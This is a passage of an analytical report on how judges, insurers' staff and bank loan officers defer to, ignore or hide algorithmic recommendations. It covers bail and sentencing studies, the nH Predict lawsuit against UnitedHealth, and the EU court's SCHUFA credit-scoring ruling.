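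| Chance of misconduct | Expected blame without a recommendation | Expected blame with a recommendation | Cost of demanding money | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 3 | 10 | Lenient either way |
| 15% | 15 | 9 | 10 | Lenient only with the recommendation |
| 25% | 25 | 15 | 10 | Money either way |

The judge has the same opinion of the 15% defendant with or without the recommendation. The recommendation changes the decision because it makes a mistake less damaging to the judge. An observer who saw only the new decision might wrongly conclude that the judge had come to trust the checklist more.

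Several anecdotes fit the model. Albright quotes a report that New York judges routinely said they released people only "because the law forced them to". In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it is to override software that rates a student as high risk: "and you're just going to let them go?" Mock jurors similarly blamed radiologists more for missing a bleed when an AI had detected it.

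### Evidence for blame over other explanations

New information can't explain most of the Kentucky effect, because judges already used the risk levels in about four-fifths of cases. Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero on the risk checklist. A judge needs little help to see that such a person is low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

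The same group is evidence against the recommendation having made judges check less. A phone call about a defendant with a minor charge and a clean record is short, so judges had little to skip. Across all defendants, judges also rejected the recommendation too often to have been approving it automatically. But Albright did not test directly for reduced checking, and some judges may have listened less closely in harder cases.

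Something other than blame could also have changed. In the invented example, the same defendants would go free if blame stayed at 100 and the downside of demanding money rose from 10 to 16.7. That could happen if judges wanted to respect the legislature's wishes or disliked having to give a reason for an override. The Kentucky data can't distinguish these motives from fear of blame.

Elections are a more direct test because they change how closely the public watches a judge without changing the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' rates of misconduct barely changed.

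This is what we would expect if judges follow the algorithm to protect themselves from blame, since a judge who releases a defendant against its advice has the most to lose during a campaign. But a judge who only wanted to look tough on crime would do the same. If judges were more likely before an election to follow recommendations to release low-risk defendants, that would be better evidence that they wanted protection from blame.

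Albright also describes research by Hausman in which release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the drop may not be due to the recommendations alone.

### Overrides that made decisions worse

Judges who respond to recommendations can still reject many of them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended either release or detention in each case. The outcome went against 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

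The 54% figure is hard for the blame-protection theory to explain, because releasing someone against a recommendation to detain should be the riskiest thing a judge can do. But the figure partly reflects the researchers' decision to count defendants who paid money bail as released. Some of these judges may have set an amount they expected to keep the defendant in jail. Judges did respond to the algorithm, and release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where its advice switched from release to detention. The risk score on the judge's report also rose there, so the drop reflects both the score and the recommendation.

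To find out whether the overrides were any good, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. This was necessary because a strict judge will have fewer released defendants who commit crimes, even if the judge is bad at telling who is dangerous. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how much misconduct would have followed if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

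The other problem is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Those defendants' behavior gives a good estimate of how everyone with similar scores would have behaved.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. These judges relied on the algorithm too little, like the kidney specialists who rejected correct diagnoses from GPT-5.

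The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, although they overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm did not use. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

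The 90% and 10% figures are estimates for the group, because most judges' individual results are too imprecise to rank the judges reliably. The figures also measure only misconduct before trial, the only thing the city's bail judges may legally consider. By that measure, most of these judges would have made better decisions by following the algorithm, but a rule forcing everyone to follow it would have made the best judges' decisions worse.

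### A tool that judges could not find

Pennsylvania's judges almost completely ignored a risk tool that the state introduced in July 2020 to help them identify people who might receive an alternative to an ordinary sentence. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges, as well as probation officers and staff of the commission that built the tool. Only two of the judges said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting what they did. The commission's data also showed no effect on sentencing.

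Distrust was only a secondary reason. Just over half of the judges supported using risk assessments somewhere in the justice system, and many wanted more data when sentencing. One called themselves a "cheerleader" for such tools but preferred the one their county already had. Algorithm aversion therefore fits this case poorly, since judges had little reason to think the tool would improve their decisions.

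The tool's history largely explains why it was useless. After years of public criticism that the tool would worsen racial bias, the commission decided not to show judges a risk score. For people at low or high risk, the sentencing form showed only "Additional Information", which meant that the judge should consider ordering a background report. For everyone else it showed "NA". A judge who saw the message could not tell directly whether the person was at low or high risk.

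None of the judges wanted to change how often they ordered these reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. A report could also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to impose that delay "because some computer program said so". Others did not know the tool existed. One didn't believe Pruss that their county used it, and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Another was attending an online training session while being interviewed.

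The message also offered judges little protection compared with Kentucky's recommendation. It advised them to gather more information but included nothing about the sentence, so a judge who followed it would still have had to defend the sentence alone. Pruss did not test this explanation, and the judges' settled habits may be enough to account for the result.

The interviews are more convincing than their small number suggests, because judges who agree to discuss a risk tool probably know more about it than most, and even they hardly used it. The judges' views of their own independence deserve more caution. Nine said, without prompting, that judges don't like being told what to do, but they did not include themselves.

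### Organisations that advertise algorithms their staff avoid

Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, found a similar gap in courts and newsrooms, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). She observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and began studying four criminal courts in the United States and France in 2015. Managers in both fields often stressed how modern and "data-driven" their organisations were, while many of their staff avoided the software.

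In the newsrooms, editors installed programs that counted each article's readers, and they encouraged writers to watch the numbers. Some writers avoided them on principle, and one found them stressful. In the courts, many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores, and a former prosecutor told Christin that "the output is only as good as the input". According to Pruss, legal professionals worried that others would use the tools to monitor their work and limit their discretion. Some responded by stalling or manipulating the data until the tools became useless.

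Albright and Esthappan both call this pattern "decoupling", a gap between how an organisation is supposed to use a system and how its staff actually use it. A court that announces evidence-based sentencing while its judges ignore the scores is overstating AI's influence. Some of the recruiters did the opposite, calling AI a mere tool while following it closely.

The managers who praise the software and the staff who avoid it are different people, so nobody has to be contradicting themselves. The same is true in some of the surveys about trust in AI. An organisation can even benefit from the gap between what its managers say and what its staff do. For example, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk tool in 2010, and the commission satisfied that order with one that had no effect on sentencing.

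Staff who override a system can make the result more or less fair. Pruss cites a study of child-neglect screening in Pennsylvania in which staff narrowed the racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations by adjusting for its limitations. Pruss also cites research finding that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

### Citing a score without deferring to it

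A judge may also ignore a score when deciding and then mention it when explaining the decision. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts in 2022 and 2023, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The judges often called risk scores "simply another tool in their toolkit". Yet most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with the judge telling the court that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions.

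The judges used the scores selectively. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tiny amount of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. In a hearing Esthappan watched, the same judge detained a defendant with a low score who had been carrying a high-capacity magazine. The judge said the tool did not count weapons, and information a tool leaves out can be a good reason to depart from its score. When a score was inconvenient, judges habitually said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

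The judges described some real deference. Judge Brown found scores most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file. Other uses had more to do with defending a decision. Judge Hall said that when a victim wanted someone locked up, "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" for setting a bond the victim opposed.

Whether a judge like Hall is deferring depends on what would have happened without the score. Suppose a judge releases a defendant with a low score and tells the court that the score guided the decision:

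| Without the score, the judge would have | Role of the score |
|---|---|
| Detained the defendant as too risky | Deference: it replaced the judge's own opinion |
| Released the defendant anyway | Justification only: it changed nothing |
| Wanted to release the defendant but given in to the victim | Blame protection: it changed the outcome but not the judge's opinion |

Judge Hall's remark could mean that judges use the score only to justify their decisions, or that they use it to protect themselves from blame. The difference matters to the defendant. If the score gives a judge the confidence to grant a release they already favoured, it influences the outcome even though the judge never deferred to its estimate of risk.

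Court transcripts can't show which of these happened, because a judge who decided every case before looking at the score could still say "guided by the score" when it matched the decision and "despite the score" when it didn't. Albright's method avoids this problem by measuring how decisions changed when the recommendation changed, whatever reasons the judges gave.

Esthappan argues that judges used scores mainly to legitimise harsh decisions. The interviews are better evidence that judges used scores selectively than that they did so mainly to justify harshness, since Judge Hall cited the score to justify leniency. Judges also had less need to protect themselves from blame when they were harsh because, as Esthappan notes, being harsher than a score suggested did them no political harm.

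Esthappan also cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. So at least 16% of the judges said they often decided in line with the recommendations but did not say they often agreed with the scores. Some of them may have reached the same decisions for their own reasons, but others may have followed advice they doubted because it was safer.

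## UnitedHealth's length-of-stay predictions and the staff who applied them

Kentucky's judges could easily override a recommendation. But staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, could lose their jobs for departing from an algorithm's length-of-stay predictions, according to the health news outlet STAT. UnitedHealth denies this and says the algorithm only supports decisions that people make. Patients and their families have been suing the company over the algorithm since November 2023, and no court has yet decided which account is true.

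### What nH Predict estimates

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. After a hospital stay, the plans cover a nursing home only while the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and can't practically get it elsewhere (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, 2026). Since July 2019, naviHealth has managed decisions about when this coverage ends for UnitedHealth's plans, using a tool called nH Predict.

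The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that nH Predict uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a database of six million, and that the resulting prediction determines when payment stops. UnitedHealth denies the paragraph of the complaint that contains both allegations. The company says nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay, how much therapy they will have, how far they will recover and what help they will need at home.

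A patient may need a longer or shorter stay than similar patients had. Past stays depended partly on what insurers would pay for, so a model trained on them can predict a short stay because insurers stopped paying for similar patients, even if those patients hadn't recovered. Even a very good estimate describes a typical patient, and if it is a median, half of all patients will stay longer.

Some insurers stopped paying almost exactly when the predicted stay ended. nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, and her insurer cut off payment on the 17th day, according to the STAT article in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes Ken Drost, 87, whose insurer wanted to end his coverage after the 16 days that naviHealth had predicted. Both patients were insured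 by Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, and reporters presumably chose them because the dates matched. Still, two independent judges would seldom pick the same day by chance, so these matches are better evidence of deference than agreement on a yes-or-no question would be.

### The guide and the target

UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide, according to STAT's summary of its investigation in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. In court, UnitedHealth has said that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow patients' progress and can approve more days but can't refuse them. By its account, a coordinator who can't establish that a stay is still necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, and only they can deny coverage. UnitedHealth says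 they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

STAT obtained internal documents showing that case managers had to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected in 2022, and within 1% in 2023, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. STAT also reported that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm when staff argued for more days, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

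The evidence for the target is stronger than the evidence about the physicians because the target appears in company documents. The claim about the physicians seems to rest more on what staff said. An employee who loses an argument with a physician can't easily tell whether the physician deferred to the algorithm or reached the same conclusion from the medical records.

UnitedHealth replied that medical directors base denials on Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric", according to another report in the AI Incident Database. That reply is about the grounds for denials, so it could be accurate even if coordinators had a target for length of stay. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) goes further and denies the whole paragraph alleging a 1% target and the dismissal of staff who missed it.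 That paragraph makes several claims, so it is unclear which of them the company disputes.

### How much room the target left

One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff would have had almost no room for judgement. But STAT's summary calls it an overall target, so staff may have had to meet it only on average, which would have let them balance a long stay against a short one.

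Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients with a predicted stay of 17 days each, or 850 days in total. Unless some patients leave early, a 3% target allows 25.5 extra days, enough to give three patients another week, while a 1% target allows 8.5, enough to give one patient another week.

Chance would also make the target hard to hit. Suppose the predictions are right on average, and the days that patients really need vary around them with a standard deviation of six. For 50 patients, the average then has a standard error of

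6 / √50 = 0.85 days,

which is 5% of 17. A coordinator who gave every patient exactly the right number of days would land within 3% of the predictions about 45% of the time, and within 1% only about 16% of the time. Over 5,000 patients, the chance of landing within 1% rises to about 95%.

A 1% target could therefore be a sensible check on a whole company's results, provided the predictions are unbiased. But a single coordinator could meet it reliably only by fitting patients' stays to the predictions. It matters a great deal how strictly supervisors applied the target to individuals, and the published accounts don't make this clear.

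### A patient predicted to need 17 days

In this invented case, Ruth is a case manager with the 50 patients described above. One of them, a woman of 82, is recovering from a hip operation. nH Predict estimates that she will need 17 days, but her clinician recommends 24 because she can't yet climb the stairs to her flat. Ruth has spoken to the patient and the clinician, and thinks the clinician is right. On day 17 she can approve another week or refer the case to a medical director, who we can assume will deny it.

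| | Ruth refers the case on day 17 | Ruth approves 24 days |
|---|---|---|
| Her target | She meets it | She uses up 7 of her 8.5 spare days |
| Her supervisor | Has nothing to ask | Asks why the stay ran 41% over |
| If she is wrong about the patient | No harm done | The insurer pays for a week of unneeded care |
| If she is right about the patient | The patient goes home too early, on a physician's decision | The patient goes home safely |

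For scale, Ken Drost's extra week in a nursing home cost $2,624.

Let p be the chance, in Ruth's opinion, that the patient needs the extra week. Let H be the weight she puts on sending home someone who needed to stay, W the weight she puts on paying for someone who didn't, and T the cost to her of going over the prediction. She approves the week only if

p × H > (1 − p) × W + T, or p > (W + T) / (W + H).

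If H and W are both 10, the target changes her decision as follows:

| Cost to Ruth of going over (T) | How sure she must be that the patient needs the week |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 50% |
| 6 | More than 80% |
| 12 | No degree of certainty is enough |

Ruth's choice is partly based on the plaintiffs' account of one of them, Frank Perry. They allege that he couldn't climb the stairs to his apartment when UnitedHealth ended his coverage in December 2023, and had to stay in a hotel.

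### Deference without trust

When T is 12, Ruth refers the case even if she is certain the patient needs 24 days. She doesn't have to trust nH Predict, understand it or even think about whether it is accurate. Her weight of advice is 1, but her opinion hasn't changed. She could truthfully say in an anonymous survey that she distrusts the software and still follow it as closely as a colleague who believes every prediction.

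The target also works differently from blame protection. A judge faces consequences for an override only if it turns out badly, but an override counts against Ruth even if the patient recovers fully, because her target is measured in days, not mistakes.

Ruth still has formal authority to approve the week, but she lacks effective authority because the prediction determines the outcome. If the prediction changed to 24 and nothing else did, she would approve the week for the same patient, with the same opinion. The prediction has this influence because of the managers who set the target, not because it persuaded Ruth. They could remove that influence tomorrow without changing the software. Training Ruth to spot the model's errors would not change the outcome, because she already knows this prediction is wrong.

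An insurer has legitimate reasons to watch how long patients stay. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and a nursing home's clinicians can recommend too many days as well as too few. A benchmark that accounts for each patient's condition is also fairer than a flat limit. Whether it is good enough to bind staff depends on how much the model misses. A database may lack details that a coordinator can find out, such as whether the patient has stairs at home.

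### How a prediction could matter if physicians never saw it

Even if UnitedHealth is right that no medical director has ever relied on nH Predict to deny care, the prediction could still affect who loses coverage. The company says coordinators use it to help set the dates for reviewing whether a stay is still necessary, though they remain responsible for the schedule. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage a week sooner than an identical patient whose next review is on day 24.

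Medical directors also decide only the cases that coordinators refer. Suppose they deny half of those cases. If coordinators refer 10 of every 100 patients, five lose coverage. If a target leads coordinators to refer 30 similar patients instead, 15 lose coverage, even though the physicians' standards haven't changed. So physicians could have made every denial while the target determined how many there were.

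### The lawsuit from 2023 to 2026

The estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) on 14 November 2023. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the case had no merit and that the company did not use nH Predict to determine coverage. An amended complaint in April 2024 named eight plaintiffs, who want to represent everyone who lost UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage benefits because of nH Predict.

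Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth admits that it covered his nursing home care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped. His family alleges that he was still too weak to go home, that their appeals failed, and that they paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. They don't give nH Predict's predicted length of stay for him, so we can't yet tell from his case whether UnitedHealth followed it. The plaintiffs allege that staff refused requests for nH Predict's reports and called them proprietary.

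In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. They depend on whether UnitedHealth followed its plan documents, which state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions.

The word "guide" therefore matters legally. If nH Predict only guided the people who made the decisions, UnitedHealth can argue that it did what its documents promised. A promise about who decides is most naturally read as a promise about formal authority, and a physician's signature on each denial might be enough to keep it. The plaintiffs have a better chance if the court also considers who had effective authority, which Tunheim has not ruled on.

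UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first round of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs. The court refused in September 2025, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

The main ruling on evidence came on 9 March 2026. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over:

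- its policies and training for nursing-home claims since January 2017
- documents discussing or analysing nH Predict, including its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions
- projected savings on care after hospital from buying naviHealth
- records of government investigations into its use of AI for these claims
- evaluation, pay and disciplinary records since November 2017 for care coordinators and medical directors
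- documents from its internal AI Review Board about nH Predict, and the names of the board's members
- the names of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

Elkins denied the plaintiffs' requests for the source code, the underlying data and medical guidelines, and general financial records. She did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, saying that argument was for later in the case. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, responded that qualified physicians, "not AI", determine medical necessity, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

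In the order, Elkins cited a Senate investigation to explain why older documents were relevant. The investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Elkins did not find that the software had caused the increase. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and its software at the same time, so comparing denials before and after can't separate their effects.

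The evaluation and pay records could provide a better test, if the plaintiffs can match them with patients' stays. STAT reported that the target for how closely stays should match the predictions narrowed from 3% to 1% between 2022 and 2023. If the target influenced staff, stays should then have moved closer to the predictions, especially for patients whose coordinators were evaluated on it. The change should have made little difference if staff treated the predictions as a guide.

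UnitedHealth first had until 30 March to produce the documents. It asked for more time, citing the volume of data and the age of the records, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadline to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The court extended the deadline again in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

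The filings of August 2026 concern the plaintiffs' argument that customers would have paid less for their plans had they known how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. On 10 August, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add the defence that private lawsuits can't challenge rates a regulator has approved. A week later, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had known about the overpayment argument for years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days after the ruling.

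As of August, neither side had questioned a witness under oath, the court had not approved a class, and the trial was more than 18 months away. The plaintiffs' account of how staff used nH Predict therefore remains an allegation, though STAT's documents support part of it.

### The "90% error rate"

In the original complaint, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate. They base this figure, according to the amended complaint, on the allegation that over 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or before federal administrative judges. It therefore doesn't measure the share of predictions that are wrong, as many readers will assume. The plaintiffs make the allegation about reversals "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they can't yet prove, and UnitedHealth denies it.

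Even if the figure is correct, it covers only the denials that somebody appealed. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of the other denials that were also wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong is then

a × r + (1 − a) × u

and nobody knows u. The plaintiffs say patients appeal only about 0.2% of denials. With that figure and a 90% success rate, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%.

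The 0.2% figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces. For Medicare Advantage, the health research organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval in 2023, and about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. KFF's figures cover all insurers and don't measure how often patients appeal when an insurer ends a stay that has already begun.

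The 90% figure may not hold for denials in general, because appealed cases may differ from the rest. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the figure too high. But the frailest patients may be least able to appeal, and their denials may be the least justified. Insurers can also give in for reasons unrelated to the merits. Drost lost two appeals, and his insurer agreed to pay just as the third hearing was about to start. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest cases that reach a judge. If so, some reversals show only that the company preferred to pay.

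A reversal is also weak evidence of how far off a prediction was. When UnitedHealth ended Glennette Kell's coverage in September 2023, an independent reviewer reversed the decision because she still needed skilled nursing. Less than two weeks later, the same reviewer upheld another denial because she no longer needed it. The first denial counts as a complete failure in the 90% figure, whether it came one day or three weeks too early. Several of the other plaintiffs lost their appeals outright.

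### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Another insurer, Cigna, faced a different allegation in March 2023, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that its doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that its system did not use AI and simply checked whether the billing codes for common, inexpensive tests matched an approved diagnosis. It also said that the system denied nobody care because it ran after treatment.

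If Cigna is right about how simple the check was, a doctor who spent ten minutes on each claim might have reached the same answer, so the speed doesn't prove the denials were wrong. Patients could still be left with a bill, though. And nobody can exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, so the people who wrote the matching rules effectively decided the claims. Ruth, by contrast, has studied her patient and formed an opinion, but the target makes it too hard for her to act on it.

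### Medicare's rules on algorithms

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage insurers in April 2023, starting in 2024. Insurers must judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or another suitably qualified professional must review a denial before it is issued. In February 2024, CMS said in guidance that insurers may use an algorithm to help with these decisions, but that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending coverage. The insurer must first reassess the patient. CMS proposed further rules specifically for AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule the following April.

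These rules would forbid an insurer from stopping payment on day 17 only because the software predicted a 17-day stay. They protect Ruth's patient less, because a medical director could reassess her on day 17, apply Medicare's criteria and sign a denial that doesn't mention nH Predict, even though Ruth would have approved another week if she had been free to. European law can go further and treat a score itself as a decision when the people who receive it rely on it heavily.

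## Credit scores and the question of who refused the loan

Loan officers at a large German bank told customers whether they could have a loan but had no say in the decision, and many of them hid this. Like the recruiters who called AI a filter, they claimed more of the decision than they had made, but unlike the recruiters, they knew they were doing so.

### Officers who could not change the answer

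Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, interviewed 39 of the bank's loan officers, 14 of its managers and 11 people at its lending software supplier. They call the software CleverLoan to keep the bank anonymous. The supplier's earlier tool only made recommendations, which officers could change or ignore. Since 2017, CleverLoan has decided on loans of up to $100,000 and set their terms. The officer types in the customer's details, clicks a button and reads out the result.

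Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with an imaginary customer, Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. Sarah, his loan officer, has known him for years and would once have approved the loan despite his occasional overdrafts and a debt to another bank. CleverLoan rejects him within minutes. Tim can offer to pay a higher interest rate, but Sarah has no way to accept.

Officers therefore had neither formal nor effective authority over these loans. Some of the effective authority passed to the supplier. After the refugee crisis of 2015, the software linked a recent move to Germany with a higher risk of default and began rejecting all applicants who had lived there for less than six months. The supplier's management board had to approve that rule. Nobody at the bank, including its managers, knew how the algorithm worked.

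The bank took the decision away from its officers because it blamed their inconsistent judgement for a high default rate. It reported fewer defaults and higher profits after the change. Fewer defaults don't prove that the software assesses applicants better, since a lender can also reduce defaults by refusing more people. But the software could still be right when a refusal surprises an officer.

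Some experienced officers regained a little control by changing what they typed. One said that entering two years in Germany instead of one could turn a refusal into an approval, because CleverLoan didn't check. The supplier's former chief executive said the company tolerated some of this but stepped in when it found a cluster of altered entries at one branch.

### Reasons the officers made up

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied what appears to be the same bank until January 2025. They observed its work for about 31 days and spoke to 55 loan officers and 15 customers. When CleverLoan refused a loan, it gave officers a page of reasons that often made little sense to them. One officer could not see why a customer with an above-average income and no debts had an "unstable financial situation".

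Many officers kept that page to themselves, for instance by not turning the screen towards the customer, and gave their own reasons. Mayer and colleagues call this "masking". Officers blamed a bad credit history or a new income threshold, whether or not that was the software's reason. One said it was convenient to mention inflation, and asked, "How should the customer know?"

Customers were often puzzled. In one meeting, an officer blamed a customer's credit history. When the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the officer insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about. Another customer said, "I guess you know best." These customers were deferring to a banker's expertise, although no banker had made the decision.

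The researchers later wrote in *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) that several customers had noticed the officers' confusion and that some moved to another bank. Masking may not have driven them away, since people refused a loan have a reason to try elsewhere however well the officer explains the decision.

The loan officers hid the AI's role mainly because they feared for their jobs. If customers learned that the job now consisted of entering data, they might apply online instead. This is a stronger reason to hide AI than the fear of seeming lazy or incompetent that workers report in surveys.

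CleverLoan had allowed the bank to move front-desk staff into lending, and these newer officers openly showed customers the refusal on the screen because it ended the argument. Mayer and colleagues also studied recruiters at a consumer goods company whose senior managers doubted their judgement. These recruiters showed the managers the AI's scores and graphs. Staff in these cases played down AI when clients valued their expertise, and emphasised it when they had little expertise or clients didn't respect the expertise they had.

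Masking can also harm the customer. Someone told that their credit record is the problem may spend months correcting it, even though the software rejected them because of their other debts. They also have no reason to use the rights that European law gives people subject to automated decisions.

### The SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Sarah couldn't provide that intervention, because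 she couldn't change the answer. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017, human involvement must be more than "a token review".

This leaves a gap when one company calculates a score and another uses it. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency whose records CleverLoan also consulted, scores how likely people are to repay. A lender turned down a consumer, known in court as OQ, on the basis of a SCHUFA score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and asked it to erase data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* reports, that Article 22 did not apply to it because it merely assisted its customers, which would mean that the lender had made the decision.

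A court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

The judges worked through three conditions, which TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* summarises. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and the judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a score. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA's computers had produced the score. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the passage in which the judges looked at what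 banks do and noted that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

The judges also reasoned that if SCHUFA were right, it would escape Article 22 because it only prepared the decision, and the bank usually couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it. They saw a risk of companies circumventing the law and a gap in people's protection, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

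Under the ruling, agencies can still use credit scores if one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law provided an exception, as the law firm Michalsons explains. But the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never object (Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*). This includes customers like those at the German bank, who didn't know there was anything to object to.

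### How much reliance is "strong"

SCHUFA correctly argued that the bank had the formal authority to lend to someone with a low score. But the CJEU made the agency's legal position depend on how lenders use the score. Under a similar test, UnitedHealth's description of its length-of-stay predictions as a guide would matter little if staff almost always followed them.

The judges did not say how strong the reliance must be. Mondaq published another analysis that asks what "draws strongly" means in practice and how anyone could recognise it. A high refusal rate is not enough, because a bank that studies every application carefully will also refuse most people with low scores. Consider two invented banks that each receive 100 applications from people with low scores:

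| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 95 | 95 |
| Would have refused without seeing the score | 90 | 30 |
| Refused because of the score | 5 | 65 |

Both banks refuse low-scoring applicants "in almost all cases", but only Bank B defers to the score. To tell the banks apart, someone would have to show their loan officers the same application with different scores and see whether their decisions changed. Kentucky's cut-off for recommending lenient bail created a similar comparison by accident.

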